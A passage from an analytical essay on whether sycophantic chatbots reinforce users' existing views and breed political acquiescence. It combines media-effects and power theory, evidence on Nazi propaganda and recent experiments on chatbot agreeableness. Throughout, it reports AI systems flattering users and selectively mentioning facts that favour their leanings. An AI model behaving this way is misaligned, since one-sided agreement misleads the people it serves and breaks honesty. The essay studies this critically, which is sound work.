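Another argument in the 1948 essay fits the clerk better. Lazarsfeld and Merton pointed out that large businesses paid for most of America's mass media and had no wish to upset a system in which they prospered. The media therefore kept reaffirming existing arrangements, but Lazarsfeld and Merton thought it mattered more that the media seldom raised basic questions about how society worked. Audiences had little basis for criticizing society, so they conformed without anyone having persuaded them to.

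An agreeable chatbot reaffirms the clerk's view every few weeks. Unlike a radio listener in 1948, she can ask questions, and she would probably get a useful answer if she asked how often the county's system rejects valid claims or who checks its decisions. But she is content, so she doesn't ask, and a chatbot that follows her lead is unlikely to raise the subject. Her lack of curiosity is enough to keep awkward facts out of the conversation, even when no sponsor is involved.

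This kind of omission also ends more easily than the one Lazarsfeld and Merton had in mind. The clerk would start asking questions that evening if the county rejected her mother's claim, and a sycophantic chatbot would then go along with her new mood as readily as it had with her old one.

### Three conditions for effective propaganda

Lazarsfeld and Merton doubted that propaganda for social causes usually worked. They argued that to succeed it needs at least one of three conditions, which they called monopolization, canalization and supplementation.

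Monopolization means that nobody in the media opposes the message. Dictatorships achieve it by force. In a free country, rival campaigns tend to cancel each other out, as the two parties' campaigns do in a presidential election. But Lazarsfeld and Merton also found monopolies in American entertainment. Millions of women thought of the radio singer Kate Smith as a hard-working mother who knew how to run a home on a small income, although she was unmarried and earned a six-figure salary. None of her many competitors set out to contradict that image.

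The clerk's chatbot has no monopoly in the ordinary sense. She has a television, a neighbour with strong opinions, and access to everything that critics of AI have published. The Facebook experiment of 2020 suggests that one source of agreement makes little difference to people who have many others, and the same probably goes for people who regularly hear disagreement. In the Kate Smith example, though, a monopoly only requires that nobody contradicts the message on one subject. The clerk may come close to that if she never discusses AI with anyone else and gets her news from the same chatbot's summaries. Sycophancy could then create a small monopoly around each user, with different content for each.

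Canalization means steering an attitude or habit that people already have. Lazarsfeld and Merton's example was toothpaste advertising, which works because people already brush their teeth and only have to pick a brand. Campaigns against racial prejudice were much harder because they opposed deep-seated attitudes. *Nazi Propaganda and the Volksgemeinschaft*, Welch's 2004 article on how Germans received the regime's message, quotes Aldous Huxley making the same point in 1936. Huxley compared the propagandist to someone who can channel a stream that is already flowing but finds no water by digging in dry ground.

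A personal chatbot meets this condition easily. The clerk has believed all her life that inspectors check the meat she buys and the lifts she rides in. A chatbot that tells her that regulators are working on AI only has to extend that trust to them. It may also know from earlier conversations which of her habits of mind to build on, whereas an advertiser in 1948 had to guess what a whole audience had in common.

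Supplementation means backing up the mass media with personal contact. The followers of Father Coughlin, a far-right Catholic priest with a national radio audience in the 1930s, met in small local groups to discuss his talks and the pamphlets that came with them. Lazarsfeld and Merton thought this combination explained much of his success. Few campaigners manage it, because organising the groups is expensive.

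A chatbot is both the mass medium and the discussion. It reaches millions of people and also answers the clerk's particular doubts, with no extra effort from anyone. It doesn't give her the company of other members, who would notice if she stopped coming. Coughlin needed that company because he wanted people to do things for him. Somebody who wants the public to do nothing can manage without meetings, so the lack of fellow members probably matters less for acquiescence than for a political movement.

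Lazarsfeld and Merton concluded that these conditions favour the existing social order, because reformers can seldom meet them. Handing decisions to AI systems is a large change to that order, so the essay is an awkward fit. The clerk's case suggests how it could still apply. The chatbot maintains the old, conservative attitude that the people in charge are competent and somebody is checking, and that attitude lets a radical change go through unopposed.

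### Contentment and consent

Whether the clerk's contentment counts as consent is part of a long debate about how to study power. In the 1950s the political scientist Robert Dahl examined who got their way in open disputes in New Haven, Connecticut. Different groups won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people can also keep a dispute from reaching the council chamber. But they still expected to find somebody with a grievance. If everybody seemed to accept the status quo, they thought, an observer couldn't tell whether the consensus was genuine.

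In *Power*, first published in 1974, Lukes (2021) argues that they stopped too soon. A can exercise power over B by making him do what he doesn't want to do, and also by shaping what he wants. Lukes suggests that the "supreme and most insidious" use of power is to keep people from having grievances at all, because they can imagine no alternative or take the existing arrangement to be natural or beneficial. Treating a lack of grievances as proof of real agreement rules out manipulated agreement by definition. Lukes adds that nobody has to plan this, since institutions and habits can keep issues out of politics without anyone deciding to. An AI company could therefore have this kind of power over the clerk while meaning only to sell her a pleasant product.

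If Lukes is right, we can't conclude that someone agrees just because she isn't complaining. His argument also gives us no reason to conclude that she has been manipulated, since she may simply be happy with a system that works. Lukes counts an influence as power over someone only if it goes against her interests, so an observer has to say what her interests are even when she sees no problem. He insists that such claims rest on testable hypotheses, but the evidence is hard to collect from a person who reports no conflict.

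John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) studies a coal valley on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. A distant British-owned company held most of the land, and the residents were very poor, yet for long periods they hardly protested. Gaventa followed the valley's history over roughly a century to see what happened when the usual controls got weaker or stronger. He argued that people stayed quiet because the company controlled their jobs and homes, and because a series of defeats had taught them to expect to lose. When the company's hold loosened, some of them began to organise. If people start to object as soon as the pressure keeping them quiet weakens, their earlier silence was not consent.

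That is a better test than asking people whether they are content, and researchers could apply it to chatbots by changing how agreeable the chatbots are. The valley is an imperfect precedent for the clerk, though, because she has never fought the overtime system and lost. Her neighbour is more like Gaventa's miners.

Resignation can turn into contentment over time. In a short encyclopedia entry, Lukes (2012) describes what the philosopher Jon Elster called adaptive preferences, in which people reduce their desires to what they think they can get. His example, from the work of Martha Nussbaum, is of Indian women who depend on men, often suffer violence and have few chances to learn a skill, yet may regard their situation as normal. The neighbour might similarly stop minding the benefits system after some years of thinking that nobody can change it. A chatbot that kept agreeing with him that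 complaining achieves nothing would contribute to this by reinforcing his low opinion of his own chances, and his objection to the system would fade without the chatbot having to dispute it.

Lukes also asks what counts as a grievance. It could be a worked-out political demand, a complaint directed at nobody in particular, or a vague unease. The clerk's colleague began her evening with something close to unease and ended it with a fairly precise account of what might be wrong with the overtime system. The conversation gave her much better material for a complaint, even if it took away her wish to complain, so a theory that grievances never form doesn't describe her well.

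### Hidden dissent

All this assumes that acquiescent people have absorbed a comforting view. In *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980), the sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner argued that they often haven't. They found that in feudal Europe and under early and modern capitalism, the ideas of the ruling class mostly helped to hold that class itself together. Peasants and workers shared those ideas far less, and went along with the system largely because they had to make a living.

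If that is right, the clerk's opinions may hardly matter. She accepts the overtime system because it comes with the job, and she would accept it just as quietly if she hated it. Her views would still be reinforced, but that would not be why she acquiesces. The objection is strongest at work, where complaining can hurt someone's chances of promotion. It is weaker in a public consultation or an election, where objecting takes only some time and the clerk's belief that nothing is wrong could decide whether she bothers.

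According to Lukes, the anthropologist James Scott studied slaves, serfs, untouchables, prisoners and others under harsh domination, and concluded that they pretended to consent in order to survive. They voiced their dissent in private and constantly looked for ways to get round their masters' demands. Lukes treats this as a challenge to the idea that subordinate people accept their rulers' beliefs. It also means that surveys can mislead, since people who are afraid will tell a pollster what they tell their masters.

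Few chatbot users live under anything like serfdom, but where they complain may still matter. Scott's subjects complained to each other, which showed them that others felt the same way and let them plan small acts of resistance together. Someone who takes the same complaint to a chatbot gets the relief of voicing it without finding any allies.

This matters most to people who object but believe they are alone. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for when people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. Each person who does this makes the others feel more isolated, so a population can sustain a system that most of its members dislike. Kuran argued that opponents of the communist governments of Eastern Europe hid their views from one another as well as from the secret police, which is why those governments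 looked secure until 1989 and then fell within months.

The mechanism relies on thresholds, an idea that both Kuran and the sociologist Mark Granovetter used. Suppose ten drivers at the clerk's firm all dislike the software that sets their routes. One will complain whatever the others do. Another will complain once she has seen one person do it, another once he has seen two, and so on up to a driver who waits for nine. The first driver's complaint prompts the second to complain, then the third joins them, and soon all ten have complained.

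Now suppose that the driver who was waiting for one colleague to complain has been telling a chatbot about her routes every evening. She dislikes the software as much as ever, but talking has relieved some of her frustration, and she now waits for two colleagues to complain before she does. One driver complains and nobody joins him. Ten drivers still dislike the software, but the number of complaints has fallen from ten to one. In this example, a slight effect on one person produces almost complete acquiescence, and a survey of opinions about the software would not detect the change.

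The chatbot could also have the opposite effect. If it instead encouraged the waiting driver to complain first, or told her that route software is generally unpopular with drivers, it could prompt complaints in an office where nobody had complained for years. But it normally can't tell her what her own colleagues think. All ten drivers could make the same complaint to the same chatbot without any of them finding out about the other nine.

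Kuran's and Scott's work shows that people often acquiesce without holding a complacent view, so reinforcement of such views is less necessary to explain acquiescence. But it also suggests a way an agreeable chatbot could keep critics quiet while confirming everything they think. For now this is a conjecture, because it depends on people talking to chatbots instead of one another and on those conversations making them less willing to speak in public.

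### Nazi propaganda and existing prejudice

Nazi Germany provides better evidence on whether propaganda that builds on existing views changes how people behave. The regime sent much the same message everywhere, but antisemitism had long been far more common in some places than in others. If propaganda works mainly by building on what people already think, it should have had more effect where prejudice was more common.

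*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places with better and worse radio access, which depended partly on transmitter locations and terrain. When the democratic Weimar government broadcast its own political news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could hear it. Once Hitler's government controlled the stations, radio helped the party recruit members and later incited ordinary people to commit antisemitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities. The broadcasts had the most effect where antisemitism was historically high, and backfired where it was historically low. A chatbot that agreed with each user would avoid that kind of backlash.

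The radio results support the idea that a message has more effect on people who already lean its way. But Adena and colleagues measured written denunciations, in which prejudice turned into action. Gitlin thought reinforcement might have this effect, whereas the premise about acquiescence requires reinforcement to keep people passive.

Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, studied how long antisemitic beliefs lasted. They used a national survey, run in 1996 and 2006, that asked Germans what they thought of Jews and had 5,300 respondents in 264 towns and cities. They classed respondents as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they share the blame for their own persecution, and whether they exploit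 their status as victims.

About 4 per cent of all respondents met this standard, compared with about 10 per cent of those born in the 1930s, who had been children under the Nazis. After adjusting for education and other differences, Voigtländer and Voth estimated that the rate for this group was 5.8 percentage points higher than the 3.6 per cent among everybody else. Nazi schooling still seemed to influence people's answers more than half a century after the regime fell.

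They measured earlier prejudice by the share of the vote that openly antisemitic parties won in each district between 1890 and 1912. In districts where those parties had won nothing, being born in the 1930s raised the chance of being a committed antisemite by about 4.3 percentage points. Their estimates imply that this effect grew by about 4 points for every additional 10 points of antisemitic vote, so it would be about 8.3 points in a district where those parties had won a tenth of the vote.

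So prior prejudice roughly doubled the effect in such a district, but the effect was substantial without it too. Voigtländer and Voth take their results as proof that a government can change beliefs on a large scale. The figure of 4.3 points supports that conclusion but doesn't settle it, because they also entered a zero for districts where no antisemitic party had stood, and some of those districts surely had many antisemites.

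"Reinforcement" may also be the wrong word for what happened to these children. Someone born in 1935 had no view of Jews for the school to strengthen. People in the town already held that view, and the child probably picked it up from parents and neighbours while the teacher was saying the same thing. In the terms of *The People's Choice*, this is closest to activation. AI is a new subject on which many people have no settled opinion, so activation may be the more useful comparison for AI too.

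Voigtländer and Voth found that the number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and party members per head in a town did not predict the extra antisemitism of the generation that grew up under the Nazis. This doesn't contradict the radio study, which measured what people, many of them adults, did at the time, whereas Voigtländer and Voth used a survey of what former schoolchildren believed in old age. They concluded that schools and the Hitler Youth were probably responsible for most of the extra antisemitism. They inferred this by elimination, because schools taught the same doctrine everywhere and their effect couldn't be tested by comparing towns. The official handbook for training the Hitler Youth gave 45 of its 105 pages to race.

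Historians who worked from documents reached a similar judgment. Kershaw (1985), in *The Hitler Myth*, traced Hitler's popularity to a consensus older than his government. Many Germans who had never voted for him already hated Marxism, wanted a strong leader and thought the Versailles treaty had wronged their country. Socialists and communists, who had grown up with other beliefs, were the least receptive to the Hitler cult throughout. Kershaw also thought that Hitler's public statements bolstered a passive antisemitism that was already widespread. Most people disliked the violence of the November 1938 pogrom, but the laws that pushed Jews out of public life and the economy were largely popular.

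The clerk's situation is closer to that passive prejudice than to the denunciations, since the prejudice allowed people to watch their neighbours lose their rights without objecting. Kershaw also describes how people could be discontented and still acquiesce. Germans grumbled constantly about corrupt and arrogant local party officials, but many supposed that Hitler didn't know what his subordinates were doing. Their trust in him helped keep them from turning complaints into opposition, as they might otherwise have done. Someone who trusted AI companies in the same way could complain a lot about the overtime system but blame only whoever had installed it.

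Welch argues that propaganda is as much about confirming opinions as about converting people, and says it helped create a largely acquiescent public in Nazi Germany. His evidence on industrial workers fits this argument less well. They remained sceptical of the claim that the regime had abolished class divisions, but some of its achievements impressed them and they cooperated when it benefited them. This is consistent with Abercrombie, Hill and Turner's argument that subordinate classes can comply without accepting the dominant ideology.

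None of these people were free to object. Kershaw notes that by 1934 the regime had locked up its critics or frightened them into silence and had a virtual monopoly of the press. By 1939, according to Welch, the security service alone had about 3,000 full-time officials and some 50,000 part-time agents, who reported what people said in conversation. *Audiences of Nazism* points out that foreign media were outside the propaganda ministry's control and could give Germans another perspective. But it was dangerous to repeat what foreign media had said, and the fear of speaking openly makes it hard for historians to tell who was content and who was pretending.

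Kershaw's last example is a remembrance ceremony in the Bavarian town of Markt Schellenberg in March 1945. The commander of the army unit called for a salute to Hitler, and neither the soldiers nor the townspeople responded. Some had presumably lost faith after the defeat at Stalingrad two years earlier, but others may never have had any, and nobody can now say how many.

Terror weakens the comparisons between places less than it weakens the general picture, because the police state covered the whole country and so can't easily explain why radio had more effect in one town than in another. The comparisons are therefore good evidence that existing prejudice made propaganda more effective. But fear and censorship were present in every town, including those where propaganda worked best, so comparing German towns can't show what the same broadcasts would have done without them. Lazarsfeld and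 Merton, writing three years after the war, thought that the media had played only a supporting part, alongside organised violence, rewards for conformity and local centres of indoctrination. The German evidence shows that reinforcement contributed to what people did and tolerated, but not that it would be enough in a country where the clerk could object without risking arrest.

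## Whether agreeable AI strengthens the views people already hold

Researchers can use randomized experiments to test the argument's third premise, that agreeable AI strengthens the views people hold. They can randomly assign people to a chatbot instructed to agree with everyone, one instructed to argue, or one left as the company released it. They can't run a comparable experiment on the influence of radio in the 1930s. The results from 2025 and 2026 look contradictory at first. Agreeable chatbots made political opinions stronger in one set of experiments, but in another, an ordinary chatbot took its users' side and still moved them away from it.

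### Short conversations about politics

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic Chatbots Inflate People's Perceptions That They Are "Better Than Average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how sure they were of it, both before and after a brief conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group talked to a version told to validate their perspective, another to a version told to question it, and a third to GPT-4o with no special instructions. A fourth group discussed cats and dogs with it as a comparison, because people's answers can drift just from being asked twice.

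*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeable chatbot raised the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable one lowered both, leaving extremity 2.28 points below the comparison group's. These shifts are small, but each followed a single short conversation.

GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly raise extremity, though the researchers had predicted that it would. This matters for the payroll clerk because she also uses a chatbot without special instructions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* rates GPT-4o as notably more sycophantic than two later models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it wasn't an unusually blunt model.

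The second experiment turned to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, with 1,019 people and GPT-5. The third, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested which part of sycophancy causes its effects. Some of the agreeable chatbots supplied facts that favoured the user's side, while others only told the user they were right. The researchers divided the disagreeable chatbots in the same way. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who had talked to an agreeable one ended up with more extreme views than people who had talked to a disagreeable one. When the chatbots supplied no facts, whether they agreed or disagreed made no difference to how extreme people's views were. Validation mostly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

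Some of that gap may come from the disagreeable chatbots, whose facts could have moved people towards the middle. Even so, praise alone apparently did little to change anyone's political views. If the clerk's chatbot only tells her that her view is sensible, it probably isn't strengthening that view much. It would strengthen it more by mentioning two laws that regulate AI and leaving out that nobody enforces them. Fox News seems to have influenced its regular viewers in a similar way, by leaving out facts.

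People also mistakenly saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so they had no reason to discount what the agreeable ones told them. Similarly, in a study by Cheng and colleagues that Iyer also summarizes, people who consulted a sycophantic chatbot about a personal quarrel came away more certain that they were in the right.

### How agreement can produce certainty

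Batista and Griffiths's model explains why one-sided facts could have this effect on someone who reasons perfectly well. A proof of only a few lines shows that a chatbot that fits its examples to each user's guess leaves average belief unchanged.

Let p(h) be the probability that a user gives to hypothesis h before the conversation. She states one hypothesis, h*, and the chance that she picks it is p(h*), so she usually states what she finds likely but sometimes states something else. The chatbot answers with an example d, and the chance of any particular example is p(d | h*), which is how often d would turn up if h* were true. She then updates by Bayes' rule:

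p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) ÷ Σ p(d | h′) p(h′)

The sum on the right runs over every hypothesis she is considering. To find her average belief after the conversation, we multiply this result by the chance that she receives d and add up over all possible examples. That chance is Σ p(d | h*) p(h*), which is the same sum, so the two cancel and leave Σ p(d | h) p(h), now added up over examples. The probabilities of all possible examples under h add up to one, so her average belief is p(h), the belief she started with. The same reasoning applies to every later conversation.

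Suppose we individually follow 100 of the people from the earlier illustration, who each give view A a 60 per cent chance and view B a 40 per cent chance. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that eight in ten examples would favour A and two would favour B if A were true, and the reverse if B were true.

1. Sixty users state A and 40 state B. Of the 60, 48 get an example that favours A and 12 get one that favours B. Of the 40, 8 get an example for A and 32 get one for B. In total 56 users have seen evidence for A and 44 have seen evidence for B.
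2. Each user started with odds of 3 to 2 on A. An example for A multiplies those odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, which makes them 6 to 1, a belief of about 86 per cent. An example for B divides them by 4, which makes them 3 to 8, or about 27 per cent.
3. The average belief in A is now 56 per cent of 86 plus 44 per cent of 27, which comes to 60.
4. The users go back and state a view drawn from their new beliefs. The average stays at 60 in every round, but individuals drift towards one end or the other. Three examples for A in a row would take a user from 60 to 99 per cent.
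5. After many rounds practically everyone is certain of something. The average can only be 60 if 60 users are certain of A and 40 are certain of B.

The first step is a little odd, since people don't usually choose at random which view to state. Someone who thinks A is more likely will normally say A. If all 100 users always state the view they think is more likely, the result changes.

Every user now begins by stating A, so each new example favours A with a chance of 0.8 and B with a chance of 0.2. The chance that a user's belief ever drops one step below its starting point is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or one in four, by a standard result about random walks. One step down is 27 per cent, where B leads, so she starts to state B and the chatbot starts to favour B. From there her chance of ever climbing back is also one in four. If x is the share of users who end up certain of A, then three quarters never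 leave A's side, and a quarter leave it, of whom a quarter return to the start and try again:

x = ¾ + ¼ × ¼ × x

This gives x = 0.8, so 80 users end up certain of A and 20 certain of B, and the average belief in A rises from 60 to 80 per cent. Whether the average changes therefore depends on how people choose what to say, but users become more certain either way.

The users who finish on B's side began by leaning towards A, so by a strict definition a few contrary examples early on converted them rather than reinforcing their views. This happens less to people with firmer views. A user who starts out 90 per cent confident in A and always states her leading view has a 95 per cent chance of ending certain of A. If the chatbot never gave a contrary example, nobody who always stated her leading view would switch to B.

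Suppose A is false. An honest chatbot that drew its examples from the real world would eventually bring all 100 users to B, whereas the agreeable one leaves 60 or 80 of them certain of A. The agreeable chatbot has reinforced their view in the counterfactual sense, because they would have abandoned A if they had used the honest one.

United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a related result that Chandra and colleagues reached with another model. The user in their model is also an ideal reasoner, but validation encourages her to come back with a bolder version of her idea, which the chatbot validates too. Such a user would become more extreme as well as more certain.

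### A guessing game with even numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested their model on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, though a natural guess is "numbers that go up by two". Over three rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them further sequences, and they restated their guess and rated how likely it was to be right.

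If someone guesses that the rule is "up by two", the sequence 8, 10, 12 seems to confirm the guess, but it also fits the real rule. The sequence 2, 8, 14 fits the real rule too, but shows that the guess is wrong. The researchers varied which kind of sequence people received.

| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Showed sequences that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
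| Praised the participant, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Showed sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with no further instructions | 5.9% |

People who used the unmodified chatbot found the rule about as rarely as those who used the one told to confirm every guess. People given random sequences found it five times as often. The differences among the lower rows are less certain. In particular, the gap between sequences that contradicted the guess and sequences that fit it could be due to chance.

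On a scale of 0 to 100, participants' confidence rose by 5.4 points with the unmodified chatbot and fell by 56.8 points with random sequences, since most people who saw random sequences soon realized that they didn't know the rule. The unmodified chatbot kept confidence 62 points higher than random sequences did. Nearly all of that effect came from preventing doubt, so the chatbot's influence would have looked small without the comparison.

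More people dropped out of the random group than the others, probably out of frustration. This can't account for much of the result. Even if a sixth of that group had left and all of them would have failed, about 25 per cent of the group would still have found the rule.

The main difficulty is applying this result to politics. The participants had formed their views a minute earlier and had nothing at stake. The chatbot was also running a game, so it may have treated each guess as a request for matching examples, which Batista and Griffiths list as one possible explanation. The experiment shows that an ordinary model can preserve a mistaken belief that better evidence would have shaken. But because everyone played with a chatbot, it doesn't show whether people who use such a model hold their beliefs more firmly than people who use none.

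### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included people who used no AI. In March 2026 they recruited about 1,500 Americans and gave each ten decisions from a set of thirty. Participants decided how much of three dollars to give to a stranger, how to divide savings between a safe account and a share fund, how much tax a made-up household owed, or whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes by 5,000 dollars and cause 10 per cent inflation. Real money depended on most of the choices. The two economists took all but one of the tasks from earlier work by other researchers, so they couldn't pick decisions that suited a particular result.

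Participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned either to go straight to the final decision or to talk for about three minutes with one of two chatbots first. One chatbot had instructions modeled on an ordinary consumer product. The other had the same instructions plus a request to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Each participant went through all three conditions on different decisions. The opening message told the chatbot which way the participant leaned, unless the participant edited it.

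The ordinary chatbot favoured the view the user already leaned towards. The economists listed 201 considerations that might come up, such as the tedium of a task or the good pay for doing it, and had another AI model record which ones the chatbot mentioned. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't, and on average 62 per cent of the considerations it mentioned were supportive. On all thirty tasks, it also agreed with and flattered users more than it disagreed with or criticized them.

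Ordinary conversations with a chatbot moved people away from their leanings. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely choices are spread). After a conversation they were 0.81 apart, about a fifth closer, and both sides had moved by similar amounts. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though clearly in only ten. It widened noticeably in one, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

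Three of the tasks inflate the headline number somewhat because they offered only two options, so a person who had chosen one could change in only one direction. When the economists used participants' certainty about the better option instead of their choice, the overall narrowing fell to 0.13 standard deviations, still clearly different from zero.

Few researchers had expected these results. When the economists described the experiment to 249 specialists in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3 per cent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would move people's views further apart.

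The second chatbot was 59 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration if it supported the user's view, and 77 per cent of the considerations it raised did so. This extra sycophancy cancelled most of the narrowing that the ordinary chatbot produced, leaving people about as far apart as if they had talked to nobody.

### Why an agreeable chatbot might loosen a view

Conlon and Schwardmann think that the ordinary chatbot's information had more effect than its bias. Someone who wants to give the stranger most of her three dollars already knows her reasons, so hearing them again adds little. She may not have noticed that the experiment had a 10 per cent chance of losing the money on the way. One mention of this risk could affect her decision more than three compliments on her generosity. A conversation in which 38 per cent of the points go against her view may well be more balanced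 than her own thinking was.

Other results fit this explanation. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations after an ordinary conversation. The narrowing was no greater on decisions where people spent longer thinking, so the chatbot wasn't merely slowing them down. The narrowing also weakened as sycophancy increased, whereas it should have strengthened if people had been reacting against obvious flattery. The share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than agreement or flattery did, much as Rathje and colleagues found that facts mattered more than validation.

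Some users may also discount flattery. That would limit the damage in Batista and Griffiths's model, which assumes that people take examples at face value. But there is little evidence that users do this. Participants who named flattery or sycophancy as a drawback of AI responded no differently from the rest, and Rathje's participants thought that the agreeable chatbots were unbiased. A simpler possibility is that a chatbot gives both sides much the same standard advice. The Financial Times' data editor has argued that chatbots tend to drive users towards mainstream opinion, according to Semafor's *AI Flattery Makes You Meaner, Study Finds* (2026).

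Participants' choices converged, yet after an ordinary conversation they were more confident that they had made the best decision, by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 on the others. They had often moved away from their first leaning, and their confidence in the side they had started on did not polarize, so this isn't the hardening of existing views that the premise describes.

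The more sycophantic chatbot comes closer to reinforcing existing views. It raised certainty more than the ordinary one did and seems to have reduced errors less. Compared with no conversation, it left average choices about the same and made people surer of them, which resembles the first version of the worked example. Some of the extra certainty was justified, since people's answers improved a little. It is also unclear from the averages whether individuals kept their positions or moved in opposite directions.

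### Why the results differ

The two studies conflict less when their conditions are matched. A conversation about cats and dogs and no conversation at all are similar baselines, because neither addresses the question being studied. Compared with these baselines, ordinary chatbots had no clear effect on political attitudes and weakened people's leanings on the thirty decisions. Chatbots told to agree made political attitudes slightly more extreme and had no effect on the gap between choices in the thirty decisions. In both studies, then, more agreement pushed towards stronger views, though from a lower starting point in the thirty decisions.

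The kind of question probably explains the lower point. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about abortion and gun control many times, so a chatbot can tell them little that would change their minds. Hardly anyone has a settled position on how many units a shop should order when it doesn't know the demand, so new considerations can matter a lot, including the unwelcome ones that even a sycophantic chatbot mentions. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on questions tied to people's identity or self-regard.

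A second difference is that people lose no money by expressing an attitude, while many of the thirty choices affected what participants earned. Someone who will lose a dollar by being wrong has a reason to listen to the other side. The clerk's opinion about who controls AI is more like an attitude. Sending in a consultation form is a choice, but none of these experiments measured anything like it.

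The guessing game used a different baseline. An ordinary chatbot looked very bad when Batista and Griffiths compared it with unbiased evidence, but rather good when Conlon and Schwardmann compared one with no input. Both results can be true of the same chatbot, because it may tell people more than they would have thought of alone but less than an even-handed source would.

The thirty decisions allow a rough estimate of that second gap, although the economists didn't test a balanced chatbot. Across their tasks and the two versions, each extra percentage point of supporting considerations was associated with about 0.01 standard deviations less narrowing between opposing sides. If that relationship held down to an even split, a balanced chatbot would bring the sides closer by roughly another tenth of a standard deviation. By that estimate, the ordinary chatbot does keep people closer to their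 existing views than a balanced one would.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the comparison. Most of the evidence on ordinary models suggests that people would hold their views just as firmly without chatbots. But their views would probably be modestly less firm if companies had trained the models to be less agreeable. Of the two comparisons, only the second involves something an AI company or a regulator can change.

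*DeliberationBench* (2026) shows how much the baseline matters when the subject is public policy. In its experiment, people discussed policy questions with six models. The gap between the parties was wider after the conversations than before, by a statistically significant amount. But the difference from the control group was not significant, as chance alone would produce one that large 7 per cent of the time. The benchmark also makes a more demanding comparison, with deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens study an issue and discuss it with one another before they answer. Those polls brought the parties closer together, and the conversations with AI showed no sign of doing so.

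People may talk to a chatbot instead of spending time on social media. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* quotes a study in which AI interactions were nearly three times less likely than social platforms to make users doubt their beliefs. This could be because chatbots reinforce existing views, or because they give better-founded answers than strangers online. We can't tell which explanation is correct from people's own reports of doubt.

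There is very little evidence on views about AI itself. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Sun and Wang (2026) on attitudes towards self-driving cars. People's attitudes were largely the same before and after they talked to a sycophantic model, but it is unclear whether the conversation kept them from changing.

### A year of conversations

Every experiment described so far used short conversations, and most participants had only one on any given subject. The clerk returns to the same subject for a year, with a chatbot that may remember what she said. Longer use could give agreement more chances to strengthen a person's views, as in the worked example, where certainty takes several rounds to build.

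Personalization could also make the chatbot more agreeable. MIT's *Personalization Features Can Make LLMs More Agreeable* describes a study in which 38 people talked with a chatbot over two weeks. Penn State (2026) reports that the model echoed a user's political views more when it could accurately infer them from the conversation. This may matter less than it appears to for a comparison with the thirty decisions, because participants there usually stated their leaning in the opening message. It matters more when the clerk asks a neutral question, such as who checks the county's benefits system. A chatbot with a record of her opinions could choose facts to suit them, while one without it would have to give a general answer.

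In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, however, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than people who used it less. We would expect the opposite if regular use made people's views easier to entrench. But frequent users differ from others in many ways, and some may have learned to get more out of a chatbot, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regular use.

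Agreement can reach people who never talk to a chatbot. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) examined replies that people wrote online with ChatGPT's help. These replies shifted much further towards the stance of the post they answered than replies people wrote themselves, whatever the writer's own politics. Replies between people on the same side reinforced the original position, while replies between opponents were slightly more moderate than usual. The same-side exchanges had the larger effect overall, so the discussion became more polarized. The study measured what people posted, and their private opinions may not have changed. But someone who posts that AI is in good hands would get more wholehearted agreement from friends who use ChatGPT to reply than those friends would have written on their own.

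### Whether chatbots will become more agreeable

Ordinary chatbots seem to be less sycophantic than the ones that strengthened political views in the experiments, but they might become more sycophantic if users reward agreement. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred agreeable chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose to talk to them, which would give companies a commercial reason to make their chatbots more agreeable.

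Conlon and Schwardmann offered people a different choice, between an ordinary chatbot and a more sycophantic one. Participants didn't know which they had talked to. They rated the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. The differences are tiny, but they go against the idea that people always want more sycophancy. Together with Rathje's result, they suggest that people like a chatbot to be on their side but see little benefit in making it more sycophantic than an ordinary one. Companies that track what users like may already have settled near the level of sycophancy users prefer.

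People also did not seek out AI where it would entrench their views. The economists asked participants which decisions they would most like to discuss with a chatbot. Participants wanted help more often with complicated problems and those with a correct answer, and less often with moral ones. The ordinary chatbot's narrowing effect was, if anything, larger on the decisions they wanted help with.

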